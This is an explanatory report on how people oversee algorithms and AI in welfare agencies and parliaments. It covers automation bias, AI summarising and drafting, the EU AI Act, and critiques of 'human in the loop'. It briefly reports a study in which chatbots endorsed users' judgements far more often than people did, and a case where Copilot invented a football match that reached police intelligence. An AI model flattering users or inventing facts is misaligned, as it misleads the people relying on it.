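### Time and the cost of an override

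Even an official who sees an error may not correct it if overrides are scarce. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can depart from a standard rule only a limited number of times, for example because good housing has few places or managers object to frequent exceptions. Each time the caseworker uses an override, they give up the good it could have done in a later case.

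In the simplest version, the caseworker has two days and one override left. The rule gives the right answer on half of all days. On the other days, an override does 10 units of good on average. Saving the override for tomorrow therefore has an expected gain of 5 units, so she should use it today only if today's case would gain at least 5. A family that would gain 4 gets no override, although the caseworker knows that the rule is wrong for them.

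Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards types of housing where places had recently opened up. They also departed from the standard rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns fit the model, but staffing and the timing of new cases could also explain the calendar effects. The researchers reconstructed the standard rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding an actual algorithm's advice. Still, the study offers a reason for low override rates that is unrelated to trust in computers. Whether people override a wrong recommendation may depend on the day it arrives.

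### Which mistake people fear

Incentives may also explain why professionals correct some errors more readily than others. The Allegheny workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A worker who overlooks an abused child may contribute to the child's death, while an unnecessary visit distresses the family but seldom has such serious consequences for the child or the worker. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, which made it harder to correct a wrong one than to investigate a family with a low score.

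In a Maryland study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, officials had sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended to judges. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high.

This limits how far the Allegheny results apply to benefit fraud. Honest claimants are harmed when their scores are too high, and the hotline workers corrected that kind of error least. A fraud officer who is blamed for missed fraud but not for wrongly stopped payments has a similar reason to let a high score stand. The officer might be excellent at spotting suspicious claims that the tool missed and still be a poor safeguard for people it wrongly flags.

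### Following, correcting or combining

People also had different roles in the studies. Sele and Chugunova's participants monitored an algorithm, starting from its answer and deciding whether to interfere. The Colorado teams made their own decisions and used the score as one piece of evidence. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between mechanical oversight and discretion. They also describe advisers at Georgia State University, who seem to have worked more like the Colorado teams. In a randomised trial there, researchers estimated that advisers chose about two-thirds of their interventions using knowledge that the algorithm did not have.

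When officials see the score may also matter. In Colorado, the team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, so its members could form a first impression without it. With most fraud tools, officials open a file because the tool has flagged it, so they already know the tool's answer and read the file to check whether it is right.

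## AI in parliaments

Parliaments use AI mainly to write, sort and shorten text. They seldom decide individual cases, so they have little use for systems that score people as likely fraudsters. *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) cites a survey from late 2022 that found 39 AI systems in 10 parliamentary chambers. Parliaments used such systems mostly to transcribe speech, classify documents and recognise patterns. Chatbots have become freely available since the survey, and anyone in a member's office can now ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to summarise a report or draft an amendment.

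### Brazil, Italy and the European Parliament

*Inteligência Artificial e Transcrições Inteligentes* (Figueiredo, 2026), written by the head of the department that produces the official record, describes how Brazil's Chamber of Deputies transcribes its sittings. The Chamber records each sitting and cuts the sound into four-minute segments. Since 2026, the speech-recognition model Whisper large v3 has turned each segment into text in about two minutes. Trained staff then revise all of the text in the Chamber's internal editing system before it enters the record, so the process keeps a human fully in the loop. Productivity has still risen by about 20 per cent, with fewer staff.

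The Chamber (Câmara dos Deputados) also uses a system called Ulysses, which compares new proposals and amendments with existing law to find similar meanings, according to *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025). The Chamber lists the expansion of its AI tools among its achievements in 2025.

The Italian Chamber of Deputies began its work on generative AI with a public call to researchers, *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa*. The call's first topic was tools that help staff prepare documentation. Taglialatela reports in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* that the pilots that followed include Norma, which handles complex documents; tools for drafting texts and amendments; and DepuChat, a chatbot for citizens. The Chamber relies on certified data and human oversight to prevent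 bias and invented content. Certified data should reduce false statements, but a summary of a certified document can still omit an important paragraph.

In the European Parliament, members write amendments with a program called AT4AM. Rangone and Megale count it among the uses of AI in drafting, although a program that only formats amendments would probably not be an AI system under the AI Act. The member who tables the amendment, or more often an assistant, checks the result.

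### Why a text is harder to oversee than a score

A summary is harder to check than a fraud flag, which a payslip can often confirm or refute. An adviser who receives a ten-page summary of a 400-page report has to judge hundreds of statements, as well as everything the summary left out. The adviser can look up each statement in the report, but to find omissions they have to read the report itself, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

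Members of parliament often don't see an AI tool's output themselves. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes how politicians depend on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks to filter and frame information for them. If an adviser uses AI, the member relies on the tool through the adviser. A well-written briefing is no longer reasonable evidence that somebody has read the report it summarises.

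If a summary drops an objection to a bill, the people whom the bill will harm may never learn that the committee did not see it, whereas someone whose benefit stops knows that something has happened and can complain. Once the error is in the law, it binds everyone, and officials who notice it usually have to apply the law anyway.

Many more people examine a bill than a benefits claim, including government lawyers, committee staff, opposition parties and often a second chamber. The opposition also has a political reason to look for mistakes. If five readers work independently and each has an even chance of noticing a problem, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. But if all five work from the same summary and it omits the problem, they will probably all miss it. Parliaments therefore have a strong safeguard against AI errors as long as their members do not all get their information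 from one tool.

### Transcription

Figueiredo reports an average word error rate of 25 per cent, ranging from 8 to 50 per cent depending on the type of meeting. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At 130 words a minute, a four-minute segment has 520 spoken words and, on average, about 130 errors. Text with that many errors is clearly not a finished record, so automation bias is unlikely to be a serious problem while the error rate is this high.

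It could become one as the software improves. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the same segment would contain about 10 errors, and the reviser would have much less reason to listen to the recording. The rate also counts every word equally. If a minister says "I did not know" and the software drops the "not", that is one error in 520 words, counted the same as a missing "the". The Brazilian system also sometimes hallucinates, producing words nobody said. A fluent invented phrase is harder to spot on the page than a garbled one.

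The system makes more mistakes with women's voices, which Figueiredo links to a shortage of female voices in the training data. If revisers get the same time for every segment, more errors will probably remain in women's speeches. The Chamber's main remedy is compulsory revision of every text, along with word lists for names and legislative terms.

Transcription is still the easiest of the four tasks to oversee, because a reviser can check any doubtful passage against the recording. Rangone and Megale place it among "ancillary" uses, which are unlikely to affect fundamental rights directly. That seems right when people revise the full record, but it would be less convincing if a parliament published unrevised transcripts, since courts in some countries consult debates to interpret a law.

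### Grouping amendments

A controversial bill can attract thousands of amendments, many of them nearly identical. Italy and Brazil use AI to group those with similar wording so that staff and members can deal with them together. Rangone and Megale warn that similar wording can have very different effects. If a clause lets an authority pass data to the police, an amendment adding "with a court order" and one adding "without a court order" differ by three letters but have opposite effects. Conversely, an amendment that deletes the clause and one that delays it for 60 years share little wording but achieve nearly the same result.

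When a tool groups amendments, a clerk can fairly easily catch one that it has put in the wrong group. If the group has 12 amendments, the clerk can read them side by side and remove the one that doesn't belong. An amendment wrongly left out of a group is much harder to notice, because the clerk would have to compare it with all the others. A list of 200 amendments has 19,900 possible pairs.

When a tool groups amendments incorrectly, the error matters most if it affects the vote. Where a chamber treats similar amendments as one, a member's proposal can fail without anyone having considered how it differed from the others. Rangone and Megale also fear that tools could reject amendments automatically, or that members could use AI to produce a flood of them to obstruct a bill. The risk of such a flood gives parliaments a good reason to want a grouping tool.

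Grouping amendments has a safeguard that the other tasks lack, because every amendment has an author who knows what it means and wants it to be heard. If the clerks publish the groups before the vote and let members object, the members harmed by a mistake can find it themselves, much as a claimant can correct an agency that hears them before it decides. This works only if members have enough time to look, and a member who has tabled 300 amendments may not check them all.

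### Summarising consultation responses

Governments and legislatures ask the public to comment on proposed laws, and a consultation can bring in more text than a team can read. The European Commission uses a system called Doris+ to group responses, find duplicates and identify common topics and attitudes. *Risks Without Rights?* lists similar systems in Britain and the United States.

Such a tool can mislead its users without inventing anything. If it combines groups whose positions are only roughly alike, it can make a minority view look like the majority's. Broad themes can also hide the reasons people gave. Suppose 10,000 people respond to a plan to move a public service online. Most support it because it will save time, but 40 explain that the identity check does not work for people who cannot hold a phone steady. The summary reports strong support and "some concerns about accessibility".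 This is accurate, but the committee does not learn that the plan would shut some people out.

A conscientious official might check the summary by reading a random sample of 200 responses. The chance that this sample contains none of the 40 is about 45 per cent. Even if one does turn up, the official has to recognise that it describes a defect and not just one person's bad experience. Sampling works well for checking whether the tool has the overall proportions right, but it can easily miss a rare and important argument.

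*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in* (2026), a paper on policymaking, says that LLMs can search more text than a team could read and produce comparisons that people can review. Both claims can be true, but the amount of text limits what people can review. They can trace each point the tool found back to the responses behind it, but finding what it overlooked would mean reading the rest, and they used the tool because there was too much to read.

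Before these tools existed, a few tired officials read or skimmed thousands of letters, and they also missed things. Rangone and Megale accept that AI can protect lawmakers from information overload. The CRAFT paper adds that people can use an LLM to question their own interpretation and find their biases. A parliament takes a smaller risk if its staff form their own view first and then use the tool to look for arguments they missed than if they read only the summary.

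### Drafting a bill

Porto Alegre, Brazil, has approved an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* describes drafting as perhaps the policymaking task that LLMs currently do best. That skill makes their errors harder to see, because a polished draft looks as if somebody has already thought it through.

A single word can change who a law covers. In a country with a million people over 65 and 300,000 disabled people, with 150,000 people in both groups, a bill that exempts people who are "over 65 and disabled" from a fee would help 150,000 people. If the draft said "over 65 or disabled", it would help 1,150,000. Both versions read naturally, so a reviewer can tell which is wrong only by knowing what the sponsor wanted. This mistake would change whether a million people have to pay the fee, whereas an agency's mistake about one claimant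 affects only that person.

Rangone and Megale also raise an objection that would apply even if the draft contained no errors. Lawmakers work out what they want partly by writing, exchanging views and debating alternatives. If they start from a finished text, they may discuss its wording and never consider the options it left out. This risk is real but predates AI, since ministries and lobbyists have long supplied members with finished drafts that reflect particular interests. Unlike with an AI draft, however, a member can usually ask a lobbyist's client what they hope to gain.

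Of the four tasks, drafting gets the most scrutiny afterwards, because members debate and vote on the text. A consultation summary influences what members think the public wants, but it may get almost no scrutiny. This makes the summary the more worrying use, even though a bill written by a machine attracts more attention.

### Whether these tools are high-risk

Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, does not mention lawmaking. The closest entry is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system comes under this point only if its intended purpose is to influence the election or the voters and people are directly exposed to its output. A system that could influence voters only incidentally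 is not covered.

AI systems for transcription, grouping amendments, summarising consultations and drafting bills all fail the first condition. They may influence how members vote on a bill, but that is not a vote in an election or referendum. The Commission's closest example is a system that uses a parliament's website to monitor which proposals and amendments elected officials submit. The Commission places this system outside point 8(b) because its purpose is to inform.

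A chatbot for citizens needs more care, because whether it falls under point 8(b) depends on what it does. One that explains how a bill becomes law is outside that point. One that asks people for their opinions and tells them which party or candidate matches them best is what the European Commission calls a voter advice application, which is on the high-risk list. General-purpose chatbots are not on the list if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy infers from this, in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), that a chatbot without such safeguards can be high-risk, and asks the Commission to say so more clearly. The final guidelines are expected by the end of 2026.

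Under point 8(a), on the administration of justice, the Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk in courts but not in parliaments. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples, classes a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk. A tool that only transcribes court hearings is not high-risk, but could become so if AI then selects or summarises the key arguments for the judge. A parliamentary committee could use the same software to summarise its hearings and draft a law without either use being high-risk.

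There are reasons for this difference. A court judgment decides a particular person's case, and that person may have no second chance, while a bill goes through public debate. Supervision would also be awkward, since an authority that answers to the government could order parliament to stop using a tool. But neither reason makes the risk small. Rangone and Megale argue that the Act overlooks lawmaking, even though its stated aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law. They divide parliamentary uses of AI into three groups. Drafting and consultation analysis are "core" uses because they form part of the decision. Grouping amendments is "quasi-core" because it can either support human judgement or end up replacing it. Transcription and summaries of legislative proposals are ancillary.

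This argument supports covering such tools under the Act, but it does not show that the Act already covers them. Rangone and Megale consider the Act hard to amend, so they propose codes of conduct and national rules instead. For ancillary uses, they think a public register would be enough. Their classification is useful, but they seem too relaxed about summaries, because a summary of a bill can mislead a member just as badly as a summary of a consultation.

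Fitsilis and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Act designates some parliamentary applications as high-risk, but they do not name the provision. They may mean point 8(b), or uses that parliaments share with other employers, such as ranking job applicants. The claim appears to be wrong for tools that help make laws.

A parliament in the EU therefore has no duty under Article 14 or Article 26 to make sure that people can oversee these tools effectively. It still has the weaker duty to support AI literacy among its staff. Data protection law adds little, because its limits on automated decisions protect the people those decisions are about, and a summary of 10,000 responses is not a decision about any of the respondents.

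### What the two sets of guidelines recommend

Parliaments have voluntary guidance instead. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad, published the guidelines by Fitsilis and colleagues in July 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) followed with its own in December 2024.

The Westminster Foundation's document contains 40 guidelines by 22 experts from 16 countries. One, on over-reliance, warns of complacency and a false sense of security. It advises parliaments to keep people involved in decisions, encourage critical thinking and regularly survey staff and members about how they see AI. These steps are sensible, but a survey of attitudes can't show whether people catch errors. The students in the 1999 flight experiment knew that their automated aid could fail and followed it anyway. For summaries, a more useful guideline is that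 AI-generated material must supplement original sources and never replace them. If the responses to a consultation remain available, a member who distrusts the summary can at least read them. Fitsilis and colleagues also want parliaments to agree minimum levels of accuracy. That is feasible for transcription, where somebody can count the wrong words, but much harder for summaries.

The IPU's *Generic risks and biases* describes over-reliance on AI as a result of poor AI literacy. Training may not be enough to prevent it, because experts show automation bias too. An adviser who understands LLMs well may still accept a summary unchecked late at night because the committee meets the next morning.

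The IPU's practical advice is better than this diagnosis. It recommends more frequent human checks on generative AI than on other systems, a digital channel for users to report bad outputs, and a test plan with measurable criteria for acceptable behaviour. Its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* says that experts must validate AI outputs and that parliaments should first experiment in a safe environment, for example with summaries and records of debates. It urges them to be "extremely cautious" about bringing AI into core legislative systems. Experimenting first makes sense if a parliament keeps the experiments separate from its work, so that, for example, advisers don't forward trial summaries to members.

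### What parliaments have adopted

The IPU keeps a list of rules that individual parliaments have approved. The Canadian House of Commons has guidelines for its employees. The European Parliament has guidelines on publicly available AI tools, and the secretariat of the Italian Chamber of Deputies has a code of conduct for them. The department that serves the Australian Senate has published a transparency statement. In Britain, committees of both houses considered guidance for members who want to use AI safely. The IPU has since added a template for parliaments that want to write their own policy, a set of example uses that includes bill drafting, and a Maturity Framework to help parliaments adopt AI with more control.

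Most of these rules apply to staff, whom a parliament employs and can instruct. Members are harder to regulate because voters choose them and no manager supervises how they prepare a speech. Many also run their own offices. The IPU warns of "shadow AI", the use of generative tools that the institution has not approved. Even if a parliament builds careful checks into its official summarising tool, advisers may still paste reports into a chatbot on their phones.

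Disclosure would at least tell readers when to be suspicious, and the IPU recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. But undisclosed AI use seems to be growing. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took British written statements and Swedish motions from before 2021, had LLMs summarise them and write new versions from the summaries, and trained a program to tell the originals from the new versions. When they applied the program to later texts, they found a steady increase in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onwards.

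The overall trend is more reliable than the classification of any single document. The researchers could use texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure how often the program wrongly flags human writing, but nobody knows for certain whether a person or AI wrote the later texts. The British results may also reflect government departments more than parliament, since written statements normally come from ministers. The study doesn't show that the texts contain mistakes, but it does show that readers can't count on AI-written text being labelled. Suvanto and colleagues also cite research in which people could identify such text only about as well as chance.

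### A football match that never took place

In January 2026, Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police in Britain, corrected what he had told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee about an error in police intelligence. His force had supplied the intelligence in the autumn of 2025 to a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which recommended keeping supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match against Aston Villa. The intelligence referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Guildford first told the committee that the error came from a Google search. He later wrote to the committee that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and apologised.

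The mistake reached parliament through an outside body's evidence, which is how legislators get much of their information. The chain of reliance ran through a police force instead of a member's staff. No parliamentary tool was involved, and internal rules on AI would not have prevented the mistake. The committee also received a wrong account of the error's source because the chief constable did not know that an officer had used AI.

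An invented match is also one of the easiest errors to expose, because anyone can look up the fixtures. If Copilot had instead left out a real match at which the visiting supporters behaved well, the police material would have contained no false statement for the committee to question.

### Members and staff as overseers

None of the experiments on automation bias described in the earlier sections tested members of parliament or their staff, so any conclusions about parliaments drawn from them rest on analogy. Uncritical reliance on AI could be less or more common in parliaments than in the experiments. Political opponents have a motive to check each other's claims, which benefits officials lack. But a member may also accept an AI summary without question because it supports the party's position. This would be selective adherence based on party loyalty instead of ethnic stereotypes.

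Research on the tools themselves does not fill this gap. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* tests six commercial models on real Romanian bills, partly to see whether political bias or invented content is the bigger problem. It notes that the question of whether politicians or their staff can rely on such tools day to day remains largely unaddressed. Even a precise error rate for each model would not show how many of the errors an adviser would catch.

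Researchers could measure this by giving one group of parliamentary advisers a long report and a summary with one serious objection removed, and giving a second group only the report. Both groups would then write a briefing. If the objection appeared in most of the second group's briefings but few of the first group's, the summary would have caused the omission. The advisers would need a realistic deadline, because most of them would probably read the report if they had a week.

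## The case against relying on human oversight

Like parliaments, governments rely on human checks that nobody has tested. Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Green found that the documents rarely cite evidence that such oversight works. When they do cite research, it is mostly to raise doubts, particularly about people relying too much on an algorithm's advice.

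Human oversight policies let an agency use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so the condition makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. Green also argues that it shifts the blame for any harm from the agency's leaders and the vendor to the overseer. Parts of this argument can hold without the others. For example, an official might catch most of a tool's errors and still take the blame for the rest.

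### What the policies ask for

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that software takes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these also let people ask for human intervention afterwards. Another 14 emphasise that officials may use their own discretion. Allegheny County, for example, stressed that supervisors have "full discretion" over the decisions its child-welfare tool informs. The remaining seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but they suggest that overseers must understand the algorithm, have the authority to disagree with it and consider all the relevant information.

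Green finds the restriction on solely automated decisions the easiest to fault. Officials already make the final decision in most high-stakes government cases, so the restriction changes nothing there. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything, although the SCHUFA and Uber rulings have since made that harder. His objection to human intervention after the decision still holds, because claimants have to know they have a right to a review, ask for one and wait for it while the harm continues.

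### Whether people can do it

Much of Green's evidence comes from the research on automation bias and on judges described earlier. He adds that London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He also doubts the usual remedies. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.

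An algorithm can also influence people who do not defer to it. Judges, law students and members of the public who saw risk scores in simulated cases gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A judge could therefore reject a score and still treat the defendant's dangerousness as the main issue, when youth or lesser guilt might otherwise have mattered more.

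In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem behind these findings as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts a system because it does a task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the system. Green concludes that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right if the official and the system have the same information, but an official with a payslip that the system didn't have has an easier task.

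The child-protection studies in Allegheny County and Colorado are the best evidence against this part of his argument. Green mentions the first, in which staff overrode many faulty scores, but contrasts it with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The Colorado trial, in which a score helped teams protect children, appeared four years after his article. These studies show that "people cannot do it" is too strong as a general claim, though fraud officers might do less well.

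Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, report that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed people, but improved it where the AI was no better than people.

What this means for an agency depends on whether the alternative is officials alone or the tool alone. Suppose officials alone decide 80 of 100 cases correctly, the tool alone decides 90 correctly, and officials with the tool decide 86 correctly. With the tool, officials get six more cases right, which matters if the law does not let the tool decide alone. But they also change more of the tool's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so overall they are not protecting claimants from its errors.

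Another reply is that a human decision can matter even if it is no more accurate than an algorithm's. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that doing justice to an individual requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, but notes Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. This reply supports giving claimants a hearing before someone who can act on what they say, but does little to justify a reviewer who clears flags without contacting the claimant.

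### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green's main example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion and received a written list of the concerns. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

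Green sees a contradiction here, because courts have no reason to use scores that may never change a sentence, and scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. His argument goes a little too far, since a judge can treat a score as one factor that matters in some cases and not in others. But his more basic criticism is sound, that the court answered doubts about the tool's accuracy by pointing to the judge, without evidence that a judge can recognise a wrong score.

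He finds similar reasoning at Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses jobseekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Wilson and colleagues call such reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also point to the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed and later withdrew. It would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, giving companies a legal incentive to claim that there was a human in the loop.

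Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects officials to override it often, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is a good rule for a fraud score when three out of four of its flags are wrong. It is less helpful for a generally accurate tool that fails in a few unusual cases that nobody can list in advance.

The claim that human oversight helps bad systems survive is also harder to prove than the claim that people miss errors. Green shows that agencies and courts cite human oversight when they defend a tool, but not that they would otherwise have given it up. MiDAS and Robodebt show that governments can adopt a bad system without using human oversight as an excuse.

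Removing the official would also remove someone a claimant can persuade, a court can question and a journalist can interview. An official who sees the same wrong flag 20 times can report it to a supervisor, though this helps only if the supervisor is willing to listen. Green does not propose removing the official, so this is an objection to full automation more than to his argument.

### The moral crumple zone

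A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this image for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they could hardly control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was plenty, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

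Elish does not think operators take the blame for every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered nothing. The public blamed the manufacturer, because the technicians could not have known and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story came out. She expects operators to be blamed when an accident attracts publicity immediately and they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

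Suppose a caseworker has to clear 60 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her eight minutes for each. The screen shows a score but no reason for it. She stops the payments of a man whose extra income was back pay, he loses his flat, and a newspaper reports it. The agency replies that the employer's letter was in the file and that the caseworker signed the decision. Both statements are true, but her manager set the target, the supplier left out the reasons, and the director bought the tool knowing that most of its flags would be wrong. If the agency disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next caseworker will work under the same conditions.

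Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

That figure also counts against the detective, since anyone who uses such a system ought to check its matches. Green accepts that operators should not be completely immune, but wants their responsibility to depend on whether the agency should have used the system at all and whether it could reasonably expect operators to catch the system's errors. In the caseworker's office, this would mean examining the target first and then the caseworker's signature.

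Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Under the AI Act, any fine would fall on an organisation rather than the caseworker, but that does not protect her from her employer or the press. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece on American federal agencies, proposes that someone should have the power to suspend a system and should accept responsibility when it fails. Responsibility would then lie closer to the people who can change the system.

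### Institutional oversight

Green wants governments to move the main check from individual decisions to the choice of algorithm. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a justification. Green would rule out some uses from the start, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

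| Algorithm | Decision requires little discretion | Decision requires much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Not very trustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions and that people can provide the oversight the agency is relying on. Green suggests testing the arrangement on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

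The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments that want surveillance technology must already publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded to them.

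A fraud score with many wrong flags would probably fail this test, because accusing somebody of fraud also requires discretion. The Colorado tool might pass because of its randomised trial. Green is therefore less opposed to human oversight than his criticism suggests, since he would accept it where an agency can show that it works. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment covers part of what he proposes, but public bodies do not have to test their overseers or get anyone's approval.

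Public approval works only if the agency tells the truth. Australia's cabinet might have reacted differently to Robodebt if the proposal had mentioned income averaging. Voters may also approve of a harsh system because it affects people they dislike, so a council vote cannot replace protections for individual rights.

The proposal also requires agencies to justify a new algorithm but not the way officials already decide. It would not have required the Colorado county to defend the racial gap that appeared when its teams worked without the tool. Rejecting an algorithm would often leave the old procedure in place, because an agency that loses a vote on new software has no deadline for reforming that procedure, though Green notes that this does not have to happen.

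### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers often fail, but wants safeguards around them. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. He argues that public bodies should likewise plan for overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives.

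His six principles apply to officials who handle cases, to auditors who review them later, or to both. A public body should justify its use of a system with evidence that the overseers can do their job, and publish the results. It should let more than one person judge where possible, and give people a way to challenge the outcome. Auditors should serve for limited periods so they do not come to depend on the body they audit, and no single supervisory institution should hold all the power.

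These principles can conflict. An auditor who changes clients every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. A second reviewer may discourage dishonesty without making the judgement more accurate, and Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out. He judges that all six principles improve incentives, but is less certain about their effect on competence. They would help most where reviewers approve flags to meet a target, and less where conscientious reviewers cannot tell which flags are wrong.

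Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but argues that fairness is harder to measure than deaths or injuries, because people disagree about what a fair decision is. A percentage presented as proof that overseers protect fundamental rights may therefore depend on an unstated choice about values.

### The people around the system

Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, summarised by Leiden University (2026), analyses effective oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Banks's opinion essay *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) concentrates on the other people in that environment. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, she argues that professional expertise comes from dealing with others and is not simply a skill that an official carries from one office to the next. Oversight therefore depends on the relationships that a system's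 users have with each other, with its developers and with the people affected by their decisions.

She worries that a confident-looking output will make professionals ask their colleagues less often. She cites a study in which leading LLMs endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. A caseworker who asks a chatbot whether she has read a file correctly is therefore more likely to be told yes than if she asks a colleague. The study concerned chatbots, so it offers little evidence about how staff react to a numerical fraud score.

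A caseworker cannot repair a biased model by herself, so her relationship with the developers matters. Banks cites her own article, *Judges-in-the-loop*, to argue that oversight by professional users alone does not prevent bias. Users can help to correct the data and monitor the model, but developers have to learn how the office works. If caseworkers keep finding that back pay has triggered a flag for undeclared income, the supplier needs to know. A short phone call to the person affected may also give a caseworker information that neither she nor the developers had.

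The Colorado results fit this account, since the teams discussed each report together. But the trial did not compare teams with people working alone, so it cannot show that discussion caused the improvement. An agency could investigate Banks's concern by recording how often caseworkers consult each other before and after it introduces a tool. Her account also suggests that remote review, such as Uber's in Kraków, is risky.

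### Full automation with strong appeal rights

If officials rarely catch errors before a decision, an agency could let the system decide and assign its staff to appeals. They would see fewer cases and have more time for each, and the claimant could point out what went wrong.

Whether appeals correct more errors than review by officials beforehand depends on how many people appeal. Appeals correct more only if the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and win is greater than the share of wrong refusals that officials would have caught.

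Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Officials who spend ten minutes reviewing each refusal need 167 hours, and if they catch 40 per cent of the errors, they correct 80. Now suppose the agency relies on appeals instead, and 30 per cent of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 10 per cent of the others. Those 140 appeals take 140 hours at an hour each, and even if 90 per cent of the justified ones succeed, they correct only 54 errors. About 45 per cent of the wrongly refused people would have to appeal for appeals to correct more errors than review. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

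An EU agency would also need a law that authorises the automated decisions and provides the safeguards described earlier. If the system is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act will still require that people can monitor and stop it, so the agency could remove officials from individual cases but would still need people to oversee the system. Administrative law generally requires a hearing before an unfavourable decision, so the system could send a notice of intended refusal but should not stop a payment immediately.

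For the process to be fair, the agency would have to give specific reasons for its decisions and keep paying existing claimants until it had decided their appeals. People would need to be able to reach somebody by telephone or in person, and the appeal officer would have to decide each case afresh, with the power to change the result. The agency should also check a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If an appeal revealed a faulty rule, the agency should correct every case the rule had affected, without waiting for more complaints. Otherwise the people least able to appeal would bear most of the errors.

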